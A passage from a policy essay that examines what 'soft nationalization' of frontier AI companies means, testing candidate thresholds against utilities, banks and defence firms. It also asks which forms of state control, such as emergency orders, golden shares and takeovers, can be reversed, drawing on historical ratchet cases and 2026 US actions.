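| Profits and tax | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

The table covers nearly every form of control from licensing to takeover, so it is a good checklist but doesn't define soft nationalization well. For example, it includes buying the whole company among the soft levers, even though Cheng and Katzke themselves consider that total nationalization.

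They also invented three scenarios to show how a government might combine the levers. In the scenario they rated low for government control, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government restricts where leading researchers may work and travel, posts liaisons in the companies to identify those researchers, and pays for joint research.

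The medium scenario begins in 2029, when American intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous combat drones. The government makes developers devote substantial resources to military AI and puts its own representatives on their boards. It also requires security clearances, restricts research exports and requires permits for advanced computing.

In the high scenario, set in 2035, a biotechnology start-up finds that its AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups or individuals. The government buys the start-up, takes over its staff and bans private work on the technique.

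These ratings measure control over companies, not over people. The "low" scenario could feel severe to a researcher because it includes rules about which countries employees may visit, which few regulated industries have.

One early reader objected that government contracts and some kinds of oversight are too weak to count as soft nationalization, since most American industries are heavily regulated without being softly nationalized. Cheng and Katzke's side agreed that the term, which was meant to cover the whole spectrum of government involvement, was a poor fit for many individual levers, especially monitoring. If most levers don't count on their own, the definition needs a rule about which combinations do, and Cheng and Katzke didn't supply one.

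Another reader doubted the prediction, arguing that a government that was really alarmed about superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles to a takeover. The reply was that officials probably want only certain kinds of control, mainly over security uses, and may get them while owning little or nothing.

### Ownership or authority

The R Street Institute uses "soft" only for equity stakes and wealth-sharing deals. Its essay recommends broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation as alternatives to nationalization, so a rule that binds every developer should not count. But it also warns that nationalization would bring licensing and compliance mandates, which makes licensing look like a sign of nationalization even where the state owns nothing. Other writers drop "soft". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*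 (2026), for example, applies "nationalize" to a policy of taking ownership stakes in private companies.

The essay in The Cairo Review sets ownership aside and asks who has custody of a model, who may use it, and who decides on its release. It expects American control to grow in three stages:

1. Visibility, through reporting, testing and security requirements.
2. Conditional permission, through a government say over some training runs, releases and users.
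3. Operational integration, through classified development, dependence on defence contracts and government direction of computing capacity.

A full takeover becomes a serious option only if these stages disappoint the government or a crisis occurs. In June the essay judged that soft nationalization was "already underway". Trump's executive order had created a voluntary way for developers to give officials up to 30 days' access to models before release, which the essay calls state access without formal state control. The Fable 5 order then went further. Anthropic had also placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations, a sign of the third stage. The essay predicts that the leading developers will end up like arms manufacturers, privately owned but bound to the state by security clearances, secret work and a duty to serve it first in a crisis.

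For China, the same essay uses the term "state steering" instead. Beijing can allocate computing power, require companies to register their models and give managers direct instructions, so it has less need to take over a company.

An event can count as soft nationalization under one definition but not another. R Street's definition would include a non-voting stake in OpenAI but not the Fable 5 order, while a test of access and release would give the opposite results. Kalash's definition includes both equity stakes and national-security vetoes, so it would cover both events.

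### The argument that there is no line

The spread of definitions makes the following argument tempting:

1. Each measure that a government adds is small.
2. No single small measure turns regulation into nationalization.
3. So no line exists between regulation and nationalization.

People can use this conclusion to support opposite claims. An official may defend each new power as a modest addition to the last and describe all of them together as regulation, while an opponent may say that the first reporting rule is already nationalization, arguing that no clear line separates it from a takeover.

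The argument has the same form as the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must also be a heap. On the grid of decisions and rights, a state can go from having no rights over a company to running it completely in 35 steps, five for each of the seven decisions. If no single step turns regulation into nationalization, a company that the state runs completely is still only regulated. By the same reasoning, if the state starts out running everything and gives up one right at a time, a company over which it has no rights is still nationalized. Since the argument leads to both conclusions, it must contain a mistake.

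One explanation is that nationalization comes in degrees. If each of 35 steps makes a company one thirty-fifth more nationalized, the claim that a single step makes no difference is almost true. But applying that claim to all 35 steps adds up the small errors, and their sum is the full difference between a private company and a state-run one.

Some cases are clear even though the boundary is vague. California's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose information, is regulation. The proposal by Schneier and Sanders to turn failed AI companies into national laboratories is nationalization. Birch, the hypothetical developer whose only customer is the defence ministry, is hard to classify. Legislators can draw an exact line through a vague area when they need one, as the United States did by setting the voting age at 18 even though people mature gradually.

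A small measure can also have a large effect. A state that raises its share of the votes from 49.9 to 50.1 percent may gain control of the whole board. Modest measures can also have a much greater effect together than separately. Birch could manage under a state veto over new customers if it already had plenty of customers, and it could manage with one dominant customer if it were free to find others. Under both restrictions, it depends on the dominant customer and can't replace it without the state's consent.

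Some people who talk about a slippery slope mean instead that each measure makes the next one more likely. That is a prediction about politics, and it could be true or false whether or not there is a sharp line where soft nationalization begins.

### Four possible lines

Even a rough threshold for soft nationalization would be useful if it sorted familiar companies sensibly. Four American examples make a fair test: an investor-owned electric utility, a large bank, the arms maker Lockheed Martin, and a nuclear power plant operator. Governments watch all four closely, but people seldom describe any of them as nationalized. If a threshold counts all four as softly nationalized, either it is too low or much of the American economy crossed it decades ago.

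| Company | Does the state hold shares? | Does it give orders to that one company? | Does it prevail in disputes about products and their use? | Would refusing the state be fatal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utility | Usually not | Yes | Often | Yes, if the order is lawful |
| Large bank | Usually not | Yes | On capital and mergers, but rarely on individual loans | Yes, if the order is lawful |
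| Lockheed Martin | No controlling stake | Yes | On exports and military use | Probably |
| Nuclear operator | Usually not | Yes | On running the reactors | Yes for its reactors |
| AI developers, December 2026 | No announced federal stake | Anthropic, in June | On Fable 5 for 18 days, but not on Anthropic's military limits | Anthropic survived one refusal |

#### The state holds shares

The shareholding test classifies most of the older companies as expected, but it does so by leaving out nearly everything the state does to them. For example, a state commission typically sets an electric utility's prices and has a say in what it builds, without owning any of its shares.

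Counting any government shareholding as soft nationalization would include companies that no government runs. The US Treasury bought stock in about 700 banks during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. *The Shareholder's Brake* (scenarica) points out that officials deliberately made those stakes temporary and largely non-voting. California's public pension funds own shares in Google's parent company, but they don't decide when Google releases a model.

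The federal government's portfolio has grown quickly. Bleeding Heartland's *Trump’s state capitalism marks a radical break in U.S. policy* counted stakes in 28 companies in June 2026, including Westinghouse, which supplies nuclear plants, and the missile business of the defence contractor L3Harris. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) puts the number at 40 by November and describes the stakes as bids for control. That description fits the golden share in U.S. Steel better than the passive stake in Intel.

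Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

#### The state gives orders to one company

All four of the older companies get individual orders. A commission sets prices for a particular utility. From 2018 to 2025, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, because the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Pentagon can require Lockheed to fill Pentagon orders before other work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant. Ordinary regulation also includes orders to single companies, such as when a health inspector closes one restaurant for a week.

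So this line is far too low. It is also easy to evade, because a law requiring every frontier developer to get permission for every release would give the state much more control than one letter did, without naming anyone.

The June order to Anthropic stood out partly because it was new. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. An order to a single company would have surprised a bank's lawyers much less. Whether an official can single out a company is important, but mostly as a question of fairness, and it is a poor measure of how many of the company's decisions the state controls.

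#### The state prevails in a disagreement

A last-word test depends on who wins when the state and the company disagree about a model's release or use. For utilities and banks, the equivalent dispute is about what they sell or how they operate. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility to keep running a coal plant it had planned to close that month. Bank regulators can block a merger but rarely choose a bank's borrowers. Lockheed needs government permission to export its fighters, and a reactor owner can't restart a plant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ordered shut.

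Whether the government or an AI developer prevails depends on the decision. For 18 days, the government prevailed over Anthropic on access to Fable 5. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. But Anthropic kept its two limits on military use, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, but the state prevailed in that case only if OpenAI had wanted to do otherwise.

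This line is closer to what most people seem to mean by control. Its worst error is that it would count drug companies as softly nationalized. The Food and Drug Administration makes the final decision on whether a new drug goes on sale in the United States, but Pfizer is still plainly a private company.

It can also be hard to tell whether the regulator or the company has prevailed. If a commission approves nearly everything a utility proposes, the utility may have learned to propose only what the commission will accept, or the commission may have come to share the utility's preferences. The R Street Institute quotes Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry is always under pressure to protect the companies in it.

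#### The company can't refuse and survive

On a simple reading of the survival test, utilities, banks, nuclear operators and Lockheed are all under state control. A utility can't move its power lines to a jurisdiction with more favourable rules. A bank can't operate without a charter, and a nuclear operator can't run a reactor without a licence. Lockheed makes nearly three quarters of its sales to the US government.

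But every company must obey the law to stay in business, so the test is informative only about demands that no law imposes. A utility or a reactor owner can usually refuse an official's private request and defend itself in court. A bank may be more cautious because it depends on its examiners' confidential ratings. Lockheed has the most to fear because the officials it refuses may also place its next order. Anthropic refused such a demand in February and survived with a court's help.

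The survival test can detect pressure that does not change a company's share ownership or licences. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, for example, investors become alarmed before officials seize any chips.

However, the test's result can change even when the state does nothing. If half of Anthropic's private customers moved to Google next year, Anthropic would find it harder to refuse the Pentagon, and the test would show more nationalization. Dependence on a private customer can look the same, since a parts maker that sells only to Apple can't refuse Apple either.

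### A narrower test

On three of the four lines, the older industries are under at least as much state control as the AI developers. Anyone who uses one of those three lines to argue that Washington has softly nationalized frontier AI would have to say the same of electric utilities.

The last-word test works best if it is narrowed to whether the state prevails on a matter that no rule has settled in advance, when no independent body can overrule it in time to make a difference. That power is close to Grossman and Hart's residual control right. The narrower test separates an official who applies a standard from one who decides at their own discretion.

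Officials who regulate medicines, utilities and nuclear reactors have some discretion, but they have to justify their use of it to someone else. The Food and Drug Administration has to judge a medicine by legal standards of safety and effectiveness, and a company can challenge a refusal in court. Utility commissions hold hearings, and the Constitution requires them to leave investors a chance of a fair return. Reactor owners can also contest an order.

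Lutnick's June letter gave Anthropic no standard to meet, and a court would probably not have ruled before the order ended. By the narrower test, Anthropic was softly nationalized for 18 days, and only in deciding who could use two models. That ended by July, though Lutnick's warning that he could reimpose the restrictions keeps the company near the threshold. On the public evidence, neither OpenAI nor Google had crossed that threshold by December.

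A vague licensing law could move all three from regulation to soft nationalization at once, if Congress also barred the courts from reviewing license refusals. A law with measurable criteria and a quick appeal would remain regulation, even if it blocked as many models.

The narrower test still misclassifies some cases. If a legislature prescribed a developer's work in such detail that officials had nothing left to decide, the result would count as regulation. The test would also miss a majority owner that chose not to interfere, as the US government largely did at General Motors. And people will disagree about how quickly a court has to act for its ruling to make a difference.

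This line is therefore the best one for deciding whether officials have taken over a company's judgement about a model, but it works badly for public accounts. Shareholdings are a better guide to whether a regulator stands to profit from a release. A lawyer looking for favouritism should compare the orders that different companies receive. A developer's board that expects a dispute with the government needs to know how many months the company could last after refusing to comply.

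### The case for dropping the term

From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to give foreigners access to Fable 5. The department wasn't choosing Anthropic's managers or its next training run. This description is clearer and easier to check than "Washington softly nationalized Anthropic in June", which readers could wrongly take to mean that the government bought stock, took a seat on the board or ordered changes to a model.

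The phrase "soft nationalization" can also bias people's judgment of a policy. The reader who objected to Cheng and Katzke's use of it worried that people who would accept some monitoring might reject the same monitoring under that name, and suggested speaking of tiers or steps instead. But the word "nationalization" can make it easier to obscure state control, since a government could truthfully deny that it was nationalizing anything while it took over every decision about release.

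The best reason to keep the phrase "soft nationalization" is that it draws attention to the combined effect of government measures. The Commerce Department, the Pentagon and Congress each consider their own measures, and a developer may have lost a good deal of independence before anyone considers them together. But a list of decisions can also show the combined effect, as well as what has changed since someone last looked.

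As of early December 2026, American governments control Anthropic in fairly few ways. The company has promised the federal government early access to some new models, and the Commerce Department says it may restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again. The Pentagon keeps Claude out of its information systems, including those that contractors run for it. Anthropic must report serious safety incidents to California. The company still decides what to train, who leads it and how to use its after-tax profits.

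## Which forms of control can be reversed

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days but kept the power to impose them again. Whether state control is reversible depends on three things:

- whether anyone can withdraw the state's legal power, and who
- whether the company can recover its staff, its investors and its place among rivals
- whether the state can give up what it has learned or copied.

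Some effects of a measure can be easier to reverse than others. President Trump withdrew Biden's reporting requirement with a signature, and no company had to be restored to its earlier form, but officials could keep any reports they had already received. In a merger, officials may learn very little about the companies' methods, but the research teams would be hard to separate afterwards.

How easily a form of control can be reversed also depends on who has to act. An official can cancel an order in an afternoon. Repealing a licensing act takes both houses of Congress and the president, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A golden share normally lasts until the state gives it up or it expires under its terms.

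### The ratchet

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, gave the best-known reason to expect that emergency powers will last. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he described how government grows through a crisis in five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its ordinary rate.
2. The crisis makes it expand suddenly.
3. It stays at the new level while the crisis lasts.
4. It shrinks afterwards, but not all the way.
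5. Ordinary growth resumes from the higher level.

The ratchet effect of a crisis is the difference between the state's power afterwards and the power it would have had without the crisis. Suppose an index of state power stands at 100 and normally rises by 2 points a year. A war raises it to 150, and five years after the war began it has fallen back to 120. Without the war it would have reached 110, so the ratchet effect is 10 points, not the full 20-point rise since the war began.

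Higgs focused mainly on what a government may decide, not how much it spends. Hiring more soldiers makes a government bigger, but conscripting them also gives it more authority. He argued that governments in a crisis turn to commands partly because commands hide costs. Taxpayers notice the bill for hiring a soldier but not what a conscript gives up. A compelled order for computing capacity could also hide costs, because some would fall on the developer's other customers and never appear in a government budget.

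Higgs gave several reasons why the fourth stage is incomplete. New agencies survive the crisis, and their staff and clients defend them. Courts set precedents that can justify later interventions. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a law that in effect raised railway workers' pay to prevent a strike, and in 1934 it drew on that decision when it let Minnesota postpone mortgage foreclosures. Higgs thought the most important reason was that people's beliefs change. Those who have lived under emergency controls find them less frightening than they expected, and some have built careers on them.

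*War-Related and Defense Expenditures* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) describes a similar pattern in public spending, in which real spending per person peaked in each world war and then settled at a higher level than before. Economists call this the displacement effect.

### What the statistical tests found

Tests of the two ideas have given mixed results. Holcombe's *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993) found apparent ratchets in American federal spending since 1800 around the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. Only those around the First World War and the Depression clearly remained after he allowed for war-related spending and for the similarity between each year's spending and the previous year's. Both occurred close to a lasting rise in the growth rate of spending, so he doubted that the ratchet was the right explanation. Beetsma, Cukierman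 and Giuliodori did find a substantial American ratchet from the Second World War in taxes and in transfers such as pensions.

*Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis* (Henry and Olekalns, 2010) found four lasting breaks in British government spending as a share of the economy, in data going back to 1836, but only two coincided with major upheavals. Recessions may have a similar effect to wars. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, which covers rich countries from 1975 to 1988, estimates that spending rose in downturns and only partly fell back, adding about 2 percent of GDP in the long run.

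Studies that include regulation come closer to what Higgs meant. *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015) examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently widened regulation without systematically changing the size of government. By contrast, *Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna, 2016) found that economic crises had mostly insignificant effects in 70 countries, and that inflation and currency crises tended to reduce regulation over the following ten years. *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) found some evidence, in a panel of 69 countries, that crisis policies persisted whichever party governed next.

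Econlib's *Government Spending* objects that a ratchet driven by wars can't explain why American spending was stable for so long before 1929 or why it has grown steadily since 1953. This objection applies better to Peacock and Wiseman than to Higgs, who assumed that government also grows between crises. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built a large state. Another participant in the Econlib discussion (2014) answered that Swedish data still show the effects of both crises, followed by only partial cutbacks.

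Higgs has said that essential parts of the ratchet lie beyond conventional economic research, according to History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*. He is probably right that budget figures can't capture a change in beliefs, but this also makes his thesis harder to refute. The studies support the ratchet only as a tendency, which is strongest for regulation after wars. They also measure whole governments, so they can't show whether a state will give up a power over one company.

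### Railways and steel

President Wilson took control of the country's railways in December 1917, when freight trains were jammed across the eastern United States. A law of March 1918 guaranteed the owners an annual payment based on their earnings in the three years to June 1917 and required the government to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. William McAdoo, the official in charge, asked Congress for five more years, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both, and the owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920.

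When the US government returned the railways to their owners after the First World War, it regulated them more tightly than before. Before the war, the federal regulator could cap fares and freight charges. Under the Transportation Act of 1920, it could also set minimum charges and block companies from issuing shares, building lines or abandoning them. The act let the government take half of any earnings above 6 percent of the value of a company's property, and it created a board to rule on labour disputes. Congress repealed the earnings rule in 1933, but railways couldn't set most of their own prices until 1980.

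The state returned the companies but kept much of the power, as Higgs would predict. How much the war contributed to this is uncertain, because Congress had been strengthening the regulator since 1906 and might have added some of these powers anyway.

British steel, by contrast, was nationalized and sold twice. A Labour government nationalized the main companies in February 1951 and lost office that October. The Conservatives passed a law in 1953 to sell them and had sold nearly all of them by the early 1960s. Labour nationalized the fourteen largest companies in 1967, and the Conservatives sold the industry again in December 1988.

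State control of the British steel industry rose and fell with the party in power, so the case is poor evidence that state control only increases. But the 1953 law that allowed the first sale also set up a public board to supervise steel prices and large investments, so the state kept some of its power over the companies. It gave up more in the second sale. The government kept a golden share that barred any investor from owning more than 15 percent, but let it expire at the end of 1993.

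The 1951 nationalization was also easier to undo than the 1967 one. In 1951 the state bought the companies' shares but left the companies as separate businesses with their own names and managers, so it could sell them one at a time. After 1967 it merged them into the British Steel Corporation. By 1988 the state no longer had fourteen separate companies to return to private owners, and the corporation had cut its workforce from about 270,000 to under 60,000. A government that wanted to be able to reverse its takeover of a frontier developer would do better to leave the developer's teams and systems as they were.

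### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop presidential emergencies from lasting indefinitely. As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, a president must give public notice of an emergency, Congress can vote to end it early, and it expires after a year unless the president renews it. There is no limit on the number of renewals.

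Roughly fifty emergencies are now in force. The Preamble's title gives 48, and other counts are slightly lower or higher. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump declared another in August 2026 over the security of the electricity grid. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* that in September Trump renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 25th annual renewal in a row.

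The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001. By June 2026, nine were still in force, the oldest of which, against Iran, dates from the 1979 hostage crisis. One more never formally ended, and presidents had revoked the other 23 or let them expire. Most emergencies therefore end, but presidents gave up less power than this suggests, because some of the 23 had successors. For example, an emergency protecting Russian uranium payments expired in 2013, but President Obama had declared a new one with the same practical effect a year earlier.

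One of the nine is directly relevant to AI. Congress repeatedly let the main export control law lapse in the 1980s and 1990s, and each time the president declared an emergency to keep its regulations in force. President George W. Bush did so again in August 2001, and that emergency was still in effect in June 2026, although Congress had passed a permanent law in 2018. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on the 2018 law and on the regulations that these emergencies had preserved.

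Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled out such votes in 1983, so Congress now needs two thirds of each house to overcome a presidential veto. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore keep an emergency going. Declaring an emergency is enough to give the president access to nearly a hundred other legal powers. Trump used his energy emergency to remove limits on his authority to direct investment under the Defense Production Act.

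### What is different about AI

Governments can return railway lines and steelworks because only one party can run them at a time. When a state copies a developer's weights, the developer still has the original, so there is nothing to give back. Officials can promise to delete their copy, but the developer can't easily check that no other copy exists. Courts can award money instead. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court recognized that a company loses its property in a trade secret once others learn it, and that the government may have to pay for the loss.

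The commercial harm from copied weights fades quickly, since a free model is likely to match them within a year, but the danger of misuse can last longer. If a model can find flaws in power-grid software, a thief who steals the government's copy two years later can still use it against any grid whose owner hasn't fixed those flaws.

Knowledge of training methods probably stays valuable for longer than any one set of weights does. An official who has watched a developer train its models can't forget how it was done, and may later work for a competitor or advise another state project. A confidentiality rule can stop the official from publishing a method, but it is much harder to enforce if the official quietly uses it.

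A company can also fall behind its competitors while it waits for an order to be lifted. The Fable 5 order seems to have been short enough to avoid this. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that paying customers went elsewhere during the freeze and that Anthropic capped use at half the normal weekly limits until 7 July, so full service took nearly four weeks to return. But an Anthropic model led Artificial Analysis's index in October, and investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion in November. A company could lose its lead during a six-month order, given that the best open-weight model was about three months behind in December.

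The order set a precedent. No judge ruled on whether giving foreigners access to a model counts as an export, so the next Commerce Secretary can use the same theory. Officials have also learned that a letter can take a leading model off the market within hours, and developers now expect such letters. This is the change in beliefs that Higgs described, and it doesn't depend on whether the restrictions return.

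### The forms ranked

The table runs roughly from the easiest form of control to reverse to the hardest.

| Form | Who can withdraw the power? | Can the company recover? | What does the state keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive shareholding | The state, by selling | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Reporting duty | Whoever made the rule | Yes | The reports |
| Withholding order | The official who issued it | After weeks, yes; after many months, perhaps not | Any test results it obtained |
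| Golden share | The state, unless the share has an expiry date | Usually, though a blocked deal may not come back | Some knowledge of the company's plans |
| Licensing law | The legislature | Established developers can; start-ups that gave up can't | Test results |
| Contract or compelled order | Either party when a contract ends; the government for an order | Yes, if it has other customers | Models it has received, if the terms allow |
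| Resident inspectors | The legislature or the agency | Yes | Knowledge of methods |
| Clearances and classification | Officials, or the legislature | Only partly, if researchers have left | Knowledge of methods and staff |
| Temporary takeover | The conservator, a court or the legislature | Less likely with each month | Possibly everything |
| Forced merger | Nobody, without breaking up the company | Not as the same companies | Little, but the companies can't unlearn each other's methods |
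| Permanent takeover | The legislature, through a sale | Probably only as a different company | Everything |

This ranking is based mostly on how well the company could recover. Someone more worried about what the state has copied and learned would rank a merger as far easier to undo, and resident inspectors as harder. The details of a measure can also matter more than its type. For example, a golden share that expires in five years is easier to undo than a reporting law that nobody has the votes to repeal.

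### When control is too easy to reverse

Control that is easy to reverse does less lasting damage, but officials can also easily impose it again. Nationalizing Anthropic would take an act of Congress and more than $2 trillion at December's share price, so a threat to do it isn't very credible. Officials needed only one letter to restrict a model. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* notes that a president can declare a national emergency at any time without Congress, and that no law defines what counts as one. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

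An official can gain as much by threatening a restriction as by imposing one. Suppose a restriction would cost Alder, one of the invented developers, $400 million, and Alder releases four models a year. If Alder expects a one in four chance of a restriction at each release unless it does what an official asks, it should be willing to give up as much as $100 million per release to avoid the risk. That adds up to $400 million a year, the full cost of a restriction, without the official ever issuing one.

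Short orders are also harder to challenge, as Legion LegalTech's abandoned lawsuit showed. American courts can sometimes hear a case after an order has lapsed, if the order was too brief for a court to review before it ended and is likely to recur. But a customer whose service has returned has little reason to pay for years of litigation.

### Whether the remedies work

The legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver propose limiting emergency powers through short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The evidence on these remedies comes mostly from individual cases.

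An expiry date works best when the people using a power can't renew it themselves. Congress let the law on independent prosecutors lapse in 1999, after both parties had come to dislike it. In March 2020 an important surveillance power from the Patriot Act expired because the two houses and Trump couldn't agree on a bill, although the government could still use it in existing investigations. The yearly expiry in the National Emergencies Act is much weaker because the president alone can renew an emergency. Presidents can also get around an expiry date by using another law, as they did when they declared emergencies to continue export controls after the original law expired.

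A power that must be renewed by vote lapses when politicians can't agree to keep it. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two thirds it needed to override him, so the emergency continued. If the law had required Congress to approve the emergency, the same majorities could have ended it by voting no.

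Legislators often approve whatever a government requests during a crisis. In September 2020 British MPs voted 330 to 24 to keep the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act, and they did so again the following March by 484 to 76. Most of those powers ended in March 2022, when the act reached its two-year limit and the emergency had eased. Ministers had to explain themselves at each vote, but the two-year limit did more to end the powers.

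Exit terms set in advance have a fairly good record when they name a date and someone other than the officials in control can enforce it. Under the 1918 railway law, McAdoo needed Congress to extend federal control, and he failed to persuade it. The golden share in British Steel ended on schedule. But neither set of terms dealt with copied knowledge. For an AI developer, a law could forbid the state to copy weights and require officials to inspect them on the company's own machines. That would be far easier to enforce than a promise to delete copies.

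Courts can restore a company quickly if they act while the order is still in force. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after he ordered it, and the owners got them back at once. Judge Lin blocked the widest measures against Anthropic within a month. But the Supreme Court didn't strike down Trump's global tariffs until February 2026, about ten months after he announced them. A frontier developer might fall behind its competitors during a delay that long.

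Diamond suggests that judges examine emergency actions more closely when a president has repeatedly declared doubtful emergencies, for example by holding hearings on the evidence and checking whether the stated reason is the real one. This would help with orders under many emergency laws, but not much with another letter like Lutnick's, because the 2018 export control law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary rules of court review. Congress would have to remove that exemption first.
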